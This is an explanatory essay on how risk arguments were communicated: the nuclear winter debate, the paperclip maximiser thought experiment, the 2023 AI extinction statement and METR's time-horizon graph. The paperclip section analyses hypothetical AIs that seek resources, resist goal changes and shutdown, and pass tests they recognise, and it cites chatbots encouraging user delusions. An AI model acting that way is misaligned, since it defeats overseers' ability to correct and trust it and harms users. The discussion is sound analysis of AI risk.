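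Climate models improved while the debate continued. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) used a three-dimensional model with oceans and appeared in Foreign Affairs, where policymakers had read Sagan's conclusions. According to Ossoff (2016), Thompson and Schneider expected something more like a "nuclear fall", apocalyptic only in the very worst case.

Some of the new physics had the opposite effect. Levi and Rothman report a simulation in which sunlight heated the smoke and lifted part of it above the weather, where rain cannot remove it. Under July conditions, ten times as much smoke remained after three weeks as in a version without this effect. The National Academies noted in 1985 that no existing model could fully simulate how smoke drives the winds that carry it.

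In 1990 the original five (Turco, Toon and colleagues) lowered their estimate in *Climate and Smoke*, which put the average midsummer cooling on land in northern mid-latitudes at 10–20°C for the most likely amounts of soot. The headline on Browne's 1990 article, *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*, was accurate. But the new estimate was hardly reassuring, because Sagan had written in a 1983 essay that a drop of 12–15°C would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States. Someone who heard only the phrase "nuclear fall", which sounds like a season people get through, could easily have missed the risk of famine.

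By then Seitz (1986) had published a harsher version of the correction, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, which told readers of The Wall Street Journal that the theory was dead. He opened with Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence, and he described the theory by its 100-megaton claim. Critics could therefore dismiss the whole theory most easily by attacking the least defensible part of its popular version.

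A failed forecast about oil fires in Kuwait did further damage. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Sagan warned on American television that if Iraq set the oil wells alight, smoke might reach the upper atmosphere and ruin harvests across much of South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, appearing with him, expected rain to remove the smoke within days. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the Gulf and cooled it by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and the harvest failures did not occur. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes and said he had not stressed the uncertainty enough.

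The fires were a fair test of whether smoke from burning oil would lift itself high enough to last, and mostly it didn't. But this was weak evidence about nuclear winter as a whole, because separate wells don't merge into a firestorm, in which one enormous column of hot air carries smoke upwards. Few people who remembered the failed forecast would have made that distinction.

### Did it change anyone's policy?

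Congress held hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the Defense Department to review the research. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) quotes the department's 1985 reply, which said that the possible climate effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war. But the department drew the opposite lesson from Sagan's. It would not rely on fear of the climate effects to restrain Soviet leaders, so it refused to relax its standards for deterrence. It also accused the Soviet side of repeating American analysis for propaganda.

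The Parade article accounts for only part of this attention. *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* (Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues, 1983), an internal report by weapons scientists at Livermore, presented preliminary findings and was dated 15 August, more than two months before the article. The US Air Force later paid for its own 90-page assessment (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988).

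There is much less evidence for the larger claim that the theory of nuclear winter helped to end the arms race. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) write in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* that it helped motivate Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to cut their arsenals and to declare in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They cite no record of a decision, though both leaders did speak about the theory. In a 1985 newspaper interview, Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and the cold summer after a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. In 2000, Gorbachev recalled that the American and Russian models had been a great stimulus to act.

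These statements show that the argument reached both men, but not that either would have acted differently without it. Gorbachev made his statement about 15 years after the events, and he also had economic reasons to want fewer weapons. Reagan had already said in an April 1982 radio address that a nuclear war cannot be won, a year and a half before Parade published Sagan's article.

If the theory did influence the two leaders, it has had little effect on their successors' nuclear planning. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, conclude that the consequences of nuclear use have stayed "only incidental" to nuclear policy. According to a 2024 National Academies report cited by Robock and colleagues, the Pentagon's models of nuclear war still cover mainly blast and some fallout, and leave out climate effects.

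### Four decades on

Research on nuclear winter declined as the Cold War ended and revived in 2007, when scientists began to model a war between India and Pakistan. Scouras and colleagues report that most of the newer studies find worldwide effects even from a small war, but that one from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found negligible effects. Robock and colleagues, who take the danger most seriously, say that 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. If a war between the United States and Russia produced 150 million tonnes, they estimate that about 6 billion people would starve, assuming, among other things, that international food trade stops.

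These figures start from soot that is already in the stratosphere. The greatest doubts, as in 1983, are about how it gets there. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, finds that fuel in cities is poorly characterised, that emissions from urban fires are highly uncertain, and that existing models often can't predict how high the smoke will rise. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with 10,400 explosions in the TTAPS baseline. The committee did no modelling and didn't link any scenario to an outcome. It asked for a programme in which different groups run their models on the same inputs and compare results. Robock and colleagues read the report as echoing the finding that smoke in the stratosphere "would trigger" a nuclear winter, but the report's own summary is less firm.

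Sagan's central claim, that smoke from burning cities could cause famine in countries no bomb had touched, has therefore survived, though it is not settled science. His figure of −25°C was too precise and, by the group's own later figures, much too cold. Telling the public that scientists agreed was premature, because no one had yet run a model in which the smoke could move with the winds it created. The claim that a 100-megaton war would be almost as bad as a 5,000-megaton one was wrong about small wars in general, because it held only under assumptions that Parade's readers never saw. Researchers now worry about small wars again, but instead of months of darkness and frost, they expect soot to stay in the stratosphere for years and reduce harvests.

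It is hard to say how much all this damaged trust. Scouras and colleagues blame the decline in official interest mainly on the end of the Cold War, and also on impractical policy proposals, unresolved uncertainties and a "problematic mixture of science and politics". Only the last clearly concerns how the scientists presented their case, and it would probably have done less damage if the corrections had not all seemed to come from their opponents. Sagan already knew two of these corrections in 1983, the milder cooling and the special assumptions behind the 100-megaton case, and could have explained both to Parade's readers in a few sentences.

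The idea of a threshold has also caused trouble, because it implies that a war below it is safe for the climate. In 1983, Sagan worried that a country might plan an attack just small enough to avoid nuclear winter, or build low-yield burrowing warheads to stay below the threshold. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026), which introduces a series of articles ahead of a United Nations study due in 2027, asks whether research on such limited wars makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

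## The paperclip maximiser: a thought experiment that readers took differently

The paperclip maximiser is the best-known thought experiment about AI risk, and people tend to agree on its story but not on its lesson. In the story, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclips and paperclip factories. Many people take this as a warning about careless instructions, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to use the example, says he meant it to be about goals that nobody gave the AI.

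### Two origins in one year

On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, posted to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. He imagined a hostile AI as pure intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, and added that this seems stupid to us only because of our moral makeup. He did not explain how the AI came by its goal.

That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) at a conference in Germany. He uses the paperclip example twice in the paper. He first uses it to show that a superintelligence need not have human motives. It could have a "completely arbitrary" goal and resist any attempt to change it. Later he explains that this might happen if "a well-meaning team of programmers" made a big mistake in designing its goal system. A few lines on, he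 warns that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it.

So careless readers did not invent the version about a badly worded wish. In 2003 it was natural to assume that programmers would write down an AI's goals. Developers now instead train a neural network on huge amounts of text and then reward it for good answers, which is what campaigners mean when they tell legislators that AI is "grown, not built".

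It isn't clear who first thought of the paperclip example. Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, and he cites other work by Yudkowsky in it. Yudkowsky believes he described the idea in a still earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

### The two claims behind the story

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separates the two claims that the example illustrates. The orthogonality thesis answers the intuition that anything so clever would realise that paperclips are pointless. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

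1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends.
2. An agent can use that skill in the service of any goal.
3. Becoming more skilled does not by itself force an agent to adopt a particular final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake.
4. Therefore more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal.

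To support the second premise, Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, imagines an alien who pays us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could work out the same thing without the alien. The third premise is more contested, because some philosophers think that anyone who fully grasped the moral facts would be motivated by them. Bostrom replies that the thesis holds even if they are right, as long as an agent can plan brilliantly without fully grasping those facts.

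In a footnote, Bostrom limits the conclusion to what is logically possible and says it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal we liked. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a copy of Yudkowsky's entry, adds that the possible designs include nice AIs as well as paperclip makers. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for defending the claim that hostile minds are possible and then arguing as if they had shown that such minds are likely. The criticism is fair against anyone who stops at the thesis, because showing that catastrophe is likely requires a further premise about which goals training tends to produce, and the paperclip story doesn't supply one.

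The other thesis is instrumental convergence, which Carlsmith's argument also relies on. Bostrom's version has roughly these steps:

1. A capable agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. For a wide range of such goals, and in a wide range of situations, the agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its goal, learns more, and gets better technology and more resources.
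3. A capable agent will tend to recognise this and act on it.
4. Therefore many intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably seek these same things.

An AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi could use the same matter and energy as the paperclip maker. It would endanger people only if it had the power to take the resources they need and expected to do better by taking them than by cooperating. Bostrom states both conditions, and he allows that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks technology that lets it expand with few resources, or if it faces rivals of similar power.

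A common first reaction is to ask for fewer paperclips. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make exactly 32. Suppose it has made them and is 99.9% sure that it counted correctly, and that another check would raise this to 99.99%. The gain is only 0.09 percentage points, but with no other goal and no downside to checking, the AI has reason to check again, and to acquire more resources for further checks. If it also had even a weak goal that the checks interfered with, it would stop once the gains became smaller than the damage. Asking for a small number therefore doesn't make the AI safe, but giving it a second goal might.

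### How the story spread

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the example to a much larger audience. In the book's version, the AI manages a factory, and its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Readers could easily assume that somebody had asked it to do that.

In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released Universal Paperclips, a browser game in which the player is the AI. According to a guide on techyes (2017), players buy machines to make paperclips, run an algorithmic hedge fund, build a quantum computer and eventually search the universe for more matter. The game teaches instrumental convergence well, because players come to want money and computing power for the sake of paperclips without anyone explaining why. But the game gives them the goal, so they have no reason to wonder how an AI would end up with it.

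Some readers found a political lesson instead. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay about the game, calls the thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and criticises Bostrom for paying too little attention to the economic system behind the race to build AI.

The version about instructions was the one that caught on among programmers and, to some extent, computer scientists. In the discussion of LWN's *Human extinction from alignment problems* (2023), a reader linked to the game and explained that computers do what we tell them to do, not what we meant to tell them. Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, says in the blog post *Let's make paperclips!* that the thought experiment is about "poorly specified" AI. Both retellings are clear, and Arun's keeps the point that the AI needs no hatred of humanity to seek resources and resist being switched off. TDWI's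 *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), written for business readers, also explains instrumental convergence well. Simplified versions have therefore kept that thesis largely intact, but they mostly omit the question of where the goal came from.

### From paperclips to squiggles

Researchers now distinguish outer misalignment, in which people give an AI the wrong goal, from inner misalignment, in which the AI acquires a different goal during training from the one they specified. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with John, who asks an AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. In the usual telling, she takes him literally and melts down the Eiffel Tower, which John might have prevented by wording his request better. But a quirk of Mary's training might instead have left her liking paperclips,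 in which case she would ignore his request and make paperclips even if he asked for a holiday in Bali.

Yudkowsky says that he had inner misalignment in mind. In 2018 he described the original idea as a complete failure of alignment that leaves a superintelligence with a goal that looks random to us. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal happens to be making tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips, although nobody in this version wanted paperclips.

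By April 2023, LessWrong's editors had renamed their entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. Its revision history shows that they also changed their account of the idea's origin. Early versions credit Bostrom, a later one credits conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and the latest credits Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. A new note at first stated that "the originally intended lesson" was inner misalignment. An editor then changed it to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this. The second wording is better, because Yudkowsky's 2003 message doesn't settle what lesson was intended, and Bostrom blames the programmers in his paper from the same year.

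The new name has not caught on with the public. Even Yudkowsky's technical entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, which he and others last updated in October 2025, still uses the old name. Anyone can picture a paperclip, but a molecular squiggle makes sense only to someone who already knows how training can go wrong.

### Understanding a wish and being moved by it

Today's language models make the literal-minded AI look dated. Someone who asks a chatbot for help getting more paperclips doesn't need to tell it not to tear down the Eiffel Tower for metal. One objection is that if systems understand what people mean, the paperclip maximiser is outdated, because it reflects an earlier expectation that AI would be excellent at engineering but very bad at conversation.

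People were raising a version of this objection long before chatbots. Yudkowsky (2004) replied on a mailing list to Keith Henson's suggestion that an AI might start to think about what paperclips are for, switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers and finally reconsider whether papers need to be fastened together. Bostrom's 2003 paper had even proposed using such understanding as a safety measure, suggesting that a superintelligence could help us work out "the real intention of our request". But that works only if the system already has the goal of helping. In *Superintelligence*, he added that an AI might understand that its programmers meant something else and still pursue the goal they had given it.

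Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same reply in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI that wants to make tiny titanium cubes could "ace a written exam on ethics" without its answers affecting what it does. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the apparent helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope, he answered with an analogy to human evolution.

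They also offer evidence from current systems. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, another page of the supplement, cites press reports of chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, including that the user had a messianic mission or that the AI was a god. Because the same models readily agree that they shouldn't do this and can describe how to avoid it, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI knows better and doesn't care.

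These cases show that a model can give the right answer when asked and still act differently, but they are much weaker evidence that it has a goal of its own. The model might act this way because its training rewarded answers that users liked, or because deep in a long conversation it failed to recognise the situation it had described sensibly in the abstract.

So the objection refutes the story about careless wording but not the one about unchosen goals. It may still weaken the second story, because language models can represent people's wishes, and a system must be able to do that before developers can train it to respect them. A thought experiment can't show how much this helps, because that depends on how training works in practice.

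### The policy inside the analogy

Readers who take the story to be about careless instructions will look for better instructions, or for a way to catch bad interpretations of them. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) proposes measuring the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did, as when a person who wants a cup of coffee gets a coffee plantation. This would be useful for software that handles people's email and bank accounts, and it would expose an AI that openly ignored a request. But a system with its own goal could score perfectly if it recognised the test. If the worry is goals that arise in training, better prompts would do little, and regulators would have to look at the developer and the training process.

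Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, reviewed how such comparisons work in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023). He argues that metaphors shape policy at five stages, from developing a technology and studying its effects to making laws and deciding court cases. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) reports that he collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups by the aspect of AI they emphasise. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives some of his examples. Calling AI a "critical strategic asset" suggests that a state should protect it from rivals, while calling it a "generally enabling technology" suggests that the state should spread it. Maas doesn't think either term is simply right or wrong, but an official who adopts one is already leaning towards a policy.

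Some analogies directly suggest a policy. The Rockefeller Foundation lists proposals for "a Food and Drug Administration for AI", which suggests that companies should need approval before selling a product, and for an equivalent of the film industry's trade association, which suggests that companies should regulate themselves. Comparisons with nuclear weapons suggest strict control of who may build AI. A critic quoted by Making Science Public (2024) objected that such controls would protect large technology companies from competition without stopping anyone from building powerful systems.

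An analogy can also change whom people blame. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) warned that describing AI in human terms tempts people to blame the machine when something goes wrong, instead of the organisations that gave it an unsuitable task. Most versions of the paperclip story have this problem, because they describe a person who gives a foolish instruction and an AI that follows it relentlessly, but rarely mention a company that chose to build and sell the AI.

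It is harder to show that any of this changes the law. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the public's metaphors for AI, starts from the view that perceptions shape decisions to regulate. That is plausible, but people may also choose the metaphor that suits a policy they already favour. To separate these two effects, researchers would need to give some readers the careless-instruction version of the paperclip story and others the unchosen-goal version, then ask both groups to choose between remedies.

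Bostrom ended the 2003 paper that introduced the paperclip maximiser by advising people to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". This would surprise many people who know the story. He gave this advice because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive sooner or later and could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons built with advanced nanotechnology.

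## The 2023 statement on extinction risk: one sentence without an argument

Unlike the paperclip story, the best-known public warning about AI doesn't try to describe how an AI might come to destroy humanity. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." More than 350 researchers, executives and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

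### Why one sentence

Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published a longer letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but few of them worked at the leading labs, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that the 22-word statement Altman did sign is hardly more nuanced, but does not call for a pause.

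David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, later told Canada's Parliament that he had initiated the new statement. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told reporters it was short because he wanted to unite experts who agreed that advanced AI was dangerous but disagreed about how it was dangerous and what to do about it. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and he told Meyer that in a longer text "people might object to small details". The preamble to the center's *Statement on AI Risk* states the modest aims of making severe risks easier to talk about and letting people know how many experts take them seriously.

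The organisers began with a few famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. The statement then spread to the labs. Brownell (2023) describes an email, apparently about this statement, that the president of the Future of Life Institute sent to a retired AI researcher in Mexico in late May. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei".

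### What the sentence leaves out

None of Carlsmith's six premises appears in the statement. It gives no mechanism, probability, date or remedy. It doesn't specify whether AI would kill people because it escaped human control or because somebody used it to design a virus. Krueger said in an Associated Press story carried by Cheddar that he was not "wedded to some particular kind of risk". The statement only ranks the risk, which assumes that the risk is more than negligible and that people can reduce it.

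The statement's comparison grew stronger as people repeated it. The signatories had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war as priorities, without claiming that the dangers were equally large. A government can reasonably give priority to two threats even when one is ten times as likely as the other. But the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose wrote of a risk "on a par" with pandemics and nuclear wars. The comparison also makes the risk from AI seem more credible by associating it with dangers that have already killed people on a large scale.

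An argument would not have taken much more space. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, a later guide to raising the subject, argues in two sentences totalling 36 words that many experts expect AI far smarter and more powerful than humans soon, and that there is a good chance we won't be able to control it. Being able to dispute either claim is useful to readers, but it makes signatures harder to collect. Anyone who thought such systems were fifty years away, for example, would have objected to "soon".

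Krueger argued more fully in his testimony that companies are trying to build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to control it, and that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He said developers can instil the goals they want only approximately, and even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take the resources people need to survive. Thorstad disputes that last step, on the grounds that a slightly wrong goal need not be worth disempowering humanity for. The 2023 statement gives no argument, so it contains no step for critics like Thorstad to dispute.

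### The names as evidence

The statement gives no argument to check, so readers have to rely on the signatories' names. The press release sorts these by credential, starting with the heads of the labs and standard textbook authors. The list is the right kind of evidence for one purpose. Hendrycks wanted to correct the belief, common even within the field, that only a "handful of doomers" worried about extinction, and a long list of eminent signatories directly refutes it.

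The list is much weaker evidence that extinction is likely. It doesn't show how many experts declined to sign or never heard about the statement. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had not signed, and neither had any leader at Meta, where he worked. If organisers used the first signatures to attract more, the signatures weren't independent either. Some signatories were also experts in other fields. Alan Robock, whose estimates of famine after a nuclear war appear above, knows a great deal about nuclear war, which the statement compares with AI, but his research has no bearing on whether an AI system would escape control.

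The signatories also disagreed widely about the odds. Hendrycks put the probability of catastrophe above 80% in 2023. That year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%. Krueger (2026) writes that disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. These figures come from different years and refer to somewhat different outcomes, so they aren't strictly comparable, but different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 10% and 80%.

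All four could sign the statement honestly, and so could someone far less worried. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1%, the superforecasters' overall figure for existential catastrophe. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million, more than ten times the official count of deaths from Covid-19. That is easily enough to make the risk a global priority. But someone who believes the chance is 1% might want more research and testing, while someone who believes it is 80% has reason to accept almost any sacrifice to stop the technology. An official who knows only that both signed cannot tell which policy the experts would support.

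A verbal description of the risk doesn't make up for the missing probability. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September 2026 whether AI could kill all humans, the closest Amodei came to an answer was calling the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". That phrase could describe a 1% chance or a 20% chance. Fortune (2026) reports that in the same month Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. His claim includes a probability and a time frame, so people can argue with it and eventually check part of it.

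### Speeches and a summit

Politicians soon began quoting the sentence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did so in the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, did so in October, a week before he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, though he added that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public debate on extreme risks, notes that the subject also came up at the White House.

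Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration at Bletchley that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It did not mention extinction or rank AI with nuclear war. Governments therefore accepted that the subject deserved a summit, but they did not adopt the wording that had made the statement famous.

The statement came before the summit, but that alone does not show that it led to the summit, because AI already had political and public attention. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May. Sunak met the same three executives on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, and his office's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. ChatGPT and the March letter had also put AI in the news. The statement most clearly affected what politicians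 said. It gave them a respectable sentence to quote without having to defend a theory of their own, and campaigners still open briefings for legislators with it.

Krueger later became a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, according to his profile at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. His appointment shows that the British government wanted people with his concerns, but it doesn't show that the statement led the government to create the institute. Krueger told Canada's Parliament that the world was still not taking the steps needed.

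The wider public paid less attention than the headlines suggested. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the statement as apparently the most successful effort of its kind at winning attention, but reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. In a test on 1,063 people, messages about extinction did worst at mobilising every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. These findings are evidence about what moves people to act, not about what they understand, and they are now dated. On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott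 and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention over the following days, helped by AI executives who called for a slowdown. People may take a warning more seriously when the person giving it has just quit a job over it.

### Vagueness, self-interest and distraction

Meyer thought the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for executives such as Altman. It made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything. Hendrycks replied that he hoped the statement would prompt people to think about policies. That is a fair defence of a first step, and the preamble set no larger goal, but because the statement names no policy, nobody can cite the signatures in support of a particular bill.

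According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say*, sceptics argued that companies profit when people overestimate their products, and that talk of distant risks can help them pre-empt rules on nearer ones. These motives are plausible for executives but don't fit Hinton, who had given up his job, or the many professors with no product to sell. They also don't settle whether the warning is true. A sensible reader would give the executives' signatures less weight without discounting the others.

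Later events haven't settled whether such warnings are sincere. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People who wanted only to sell more AI would be unlikely to ask for this. On the other hand, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) observes that Anthropic's proposal for a global pause applied only if no competitor took advantage of it, a condition few people expect to be met soon.

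The most common objection in 2023 was that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the Terminator films. Hendrycks answered that society can manage present harms and prepare for future ones at the same time.

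*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this with three online experiments on 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone.

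The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, as intended, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The adjusted p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

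| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
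| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is a fall. It is also the largest change in the table, and its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it was worth checking, but it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group of that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

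This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but it is weaker evidence about legislatures. A committee that uses its only AI hearing of the year to discuss extinction can't use it to discuss bias, even if its members worry about both, and a survey of readers wouldn't detect that. Neither side has comparable evidence on how officials divide their time.

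### Adding a demand, then an accusation

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which is also one sentence long. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety described its 2023 statement as an attempt to establish consensus about the risks, and the new one as combining consensus with a call for action. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. Other signatories include Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry.

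A demand is easier to evaluate than a priority, because readers can ask what it would forbid and when it would end. But the sentence doesn't define superintelligence or specify who would judge whether scientists agree. Even its signatories had room to interpret it. In a written comment quoted by The Daily Beast, Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The institute's poll of 2,000 American adults, reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), is similarly ambiguous, because the 64% who supported restrictions include both people who wanted superhuman AI suspended until someone proves it safe and people who wanted it banned outright.

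*The MisAnthropic Statement* was published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In three sentences, it accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself calls dangerous, of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and it concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that the center "joined" the coalition. But in the center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) says that the center led the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

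The coalition included Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that its members "disagree on almost everything". Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributes this breadth partly to wording so vague that almost anyone could sign. The complaint about regulation supports this, since people who want stricter laws can take "self-serving" to mean too weak, while those who want fewer can take it to mean that Anthropic is trying to burden its competitors.

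Still, readers can check more of this statement than of the one from 2023. Constantin reports the center's charge that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and anyone can compare the two versions of that policy. Anthropic had defended its record in September, when Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company as saying it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A company could fit that description and still be unsafe, because the description compares it only with its rivals. Hendrycks, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe signed both statements. Amodei also signed the one from 2023.

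## METR's time-horizon graph: one curve for AI progress

The 2023 statement gave officials a priority but no measure they could track from year to year. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes a graph that provides one. It plots each major AI model's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. When the graph first appeared in March 2025, the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The graph reduces thousands of attempts at a couple of hundred tasks to one rising line. Its familiar units, minutes and hours of human work, helped it spread but also make it easy to misread.

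### From timed experts to a curve

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and an automatic test of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the task lengths come from timing contractors with about five years of relevant experience, who work as fast as they can with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average would be two and a half.

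An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools and work in steps, then attempts each task several times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1, to the agent's successes and failures. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe a model equivalent to this one:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β log₂ t)))

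Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task, in minutes. Each agent has its own estimated α and β. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. Because the logarithm is base 2, each doubling of t subtracts β from the inner bracket.

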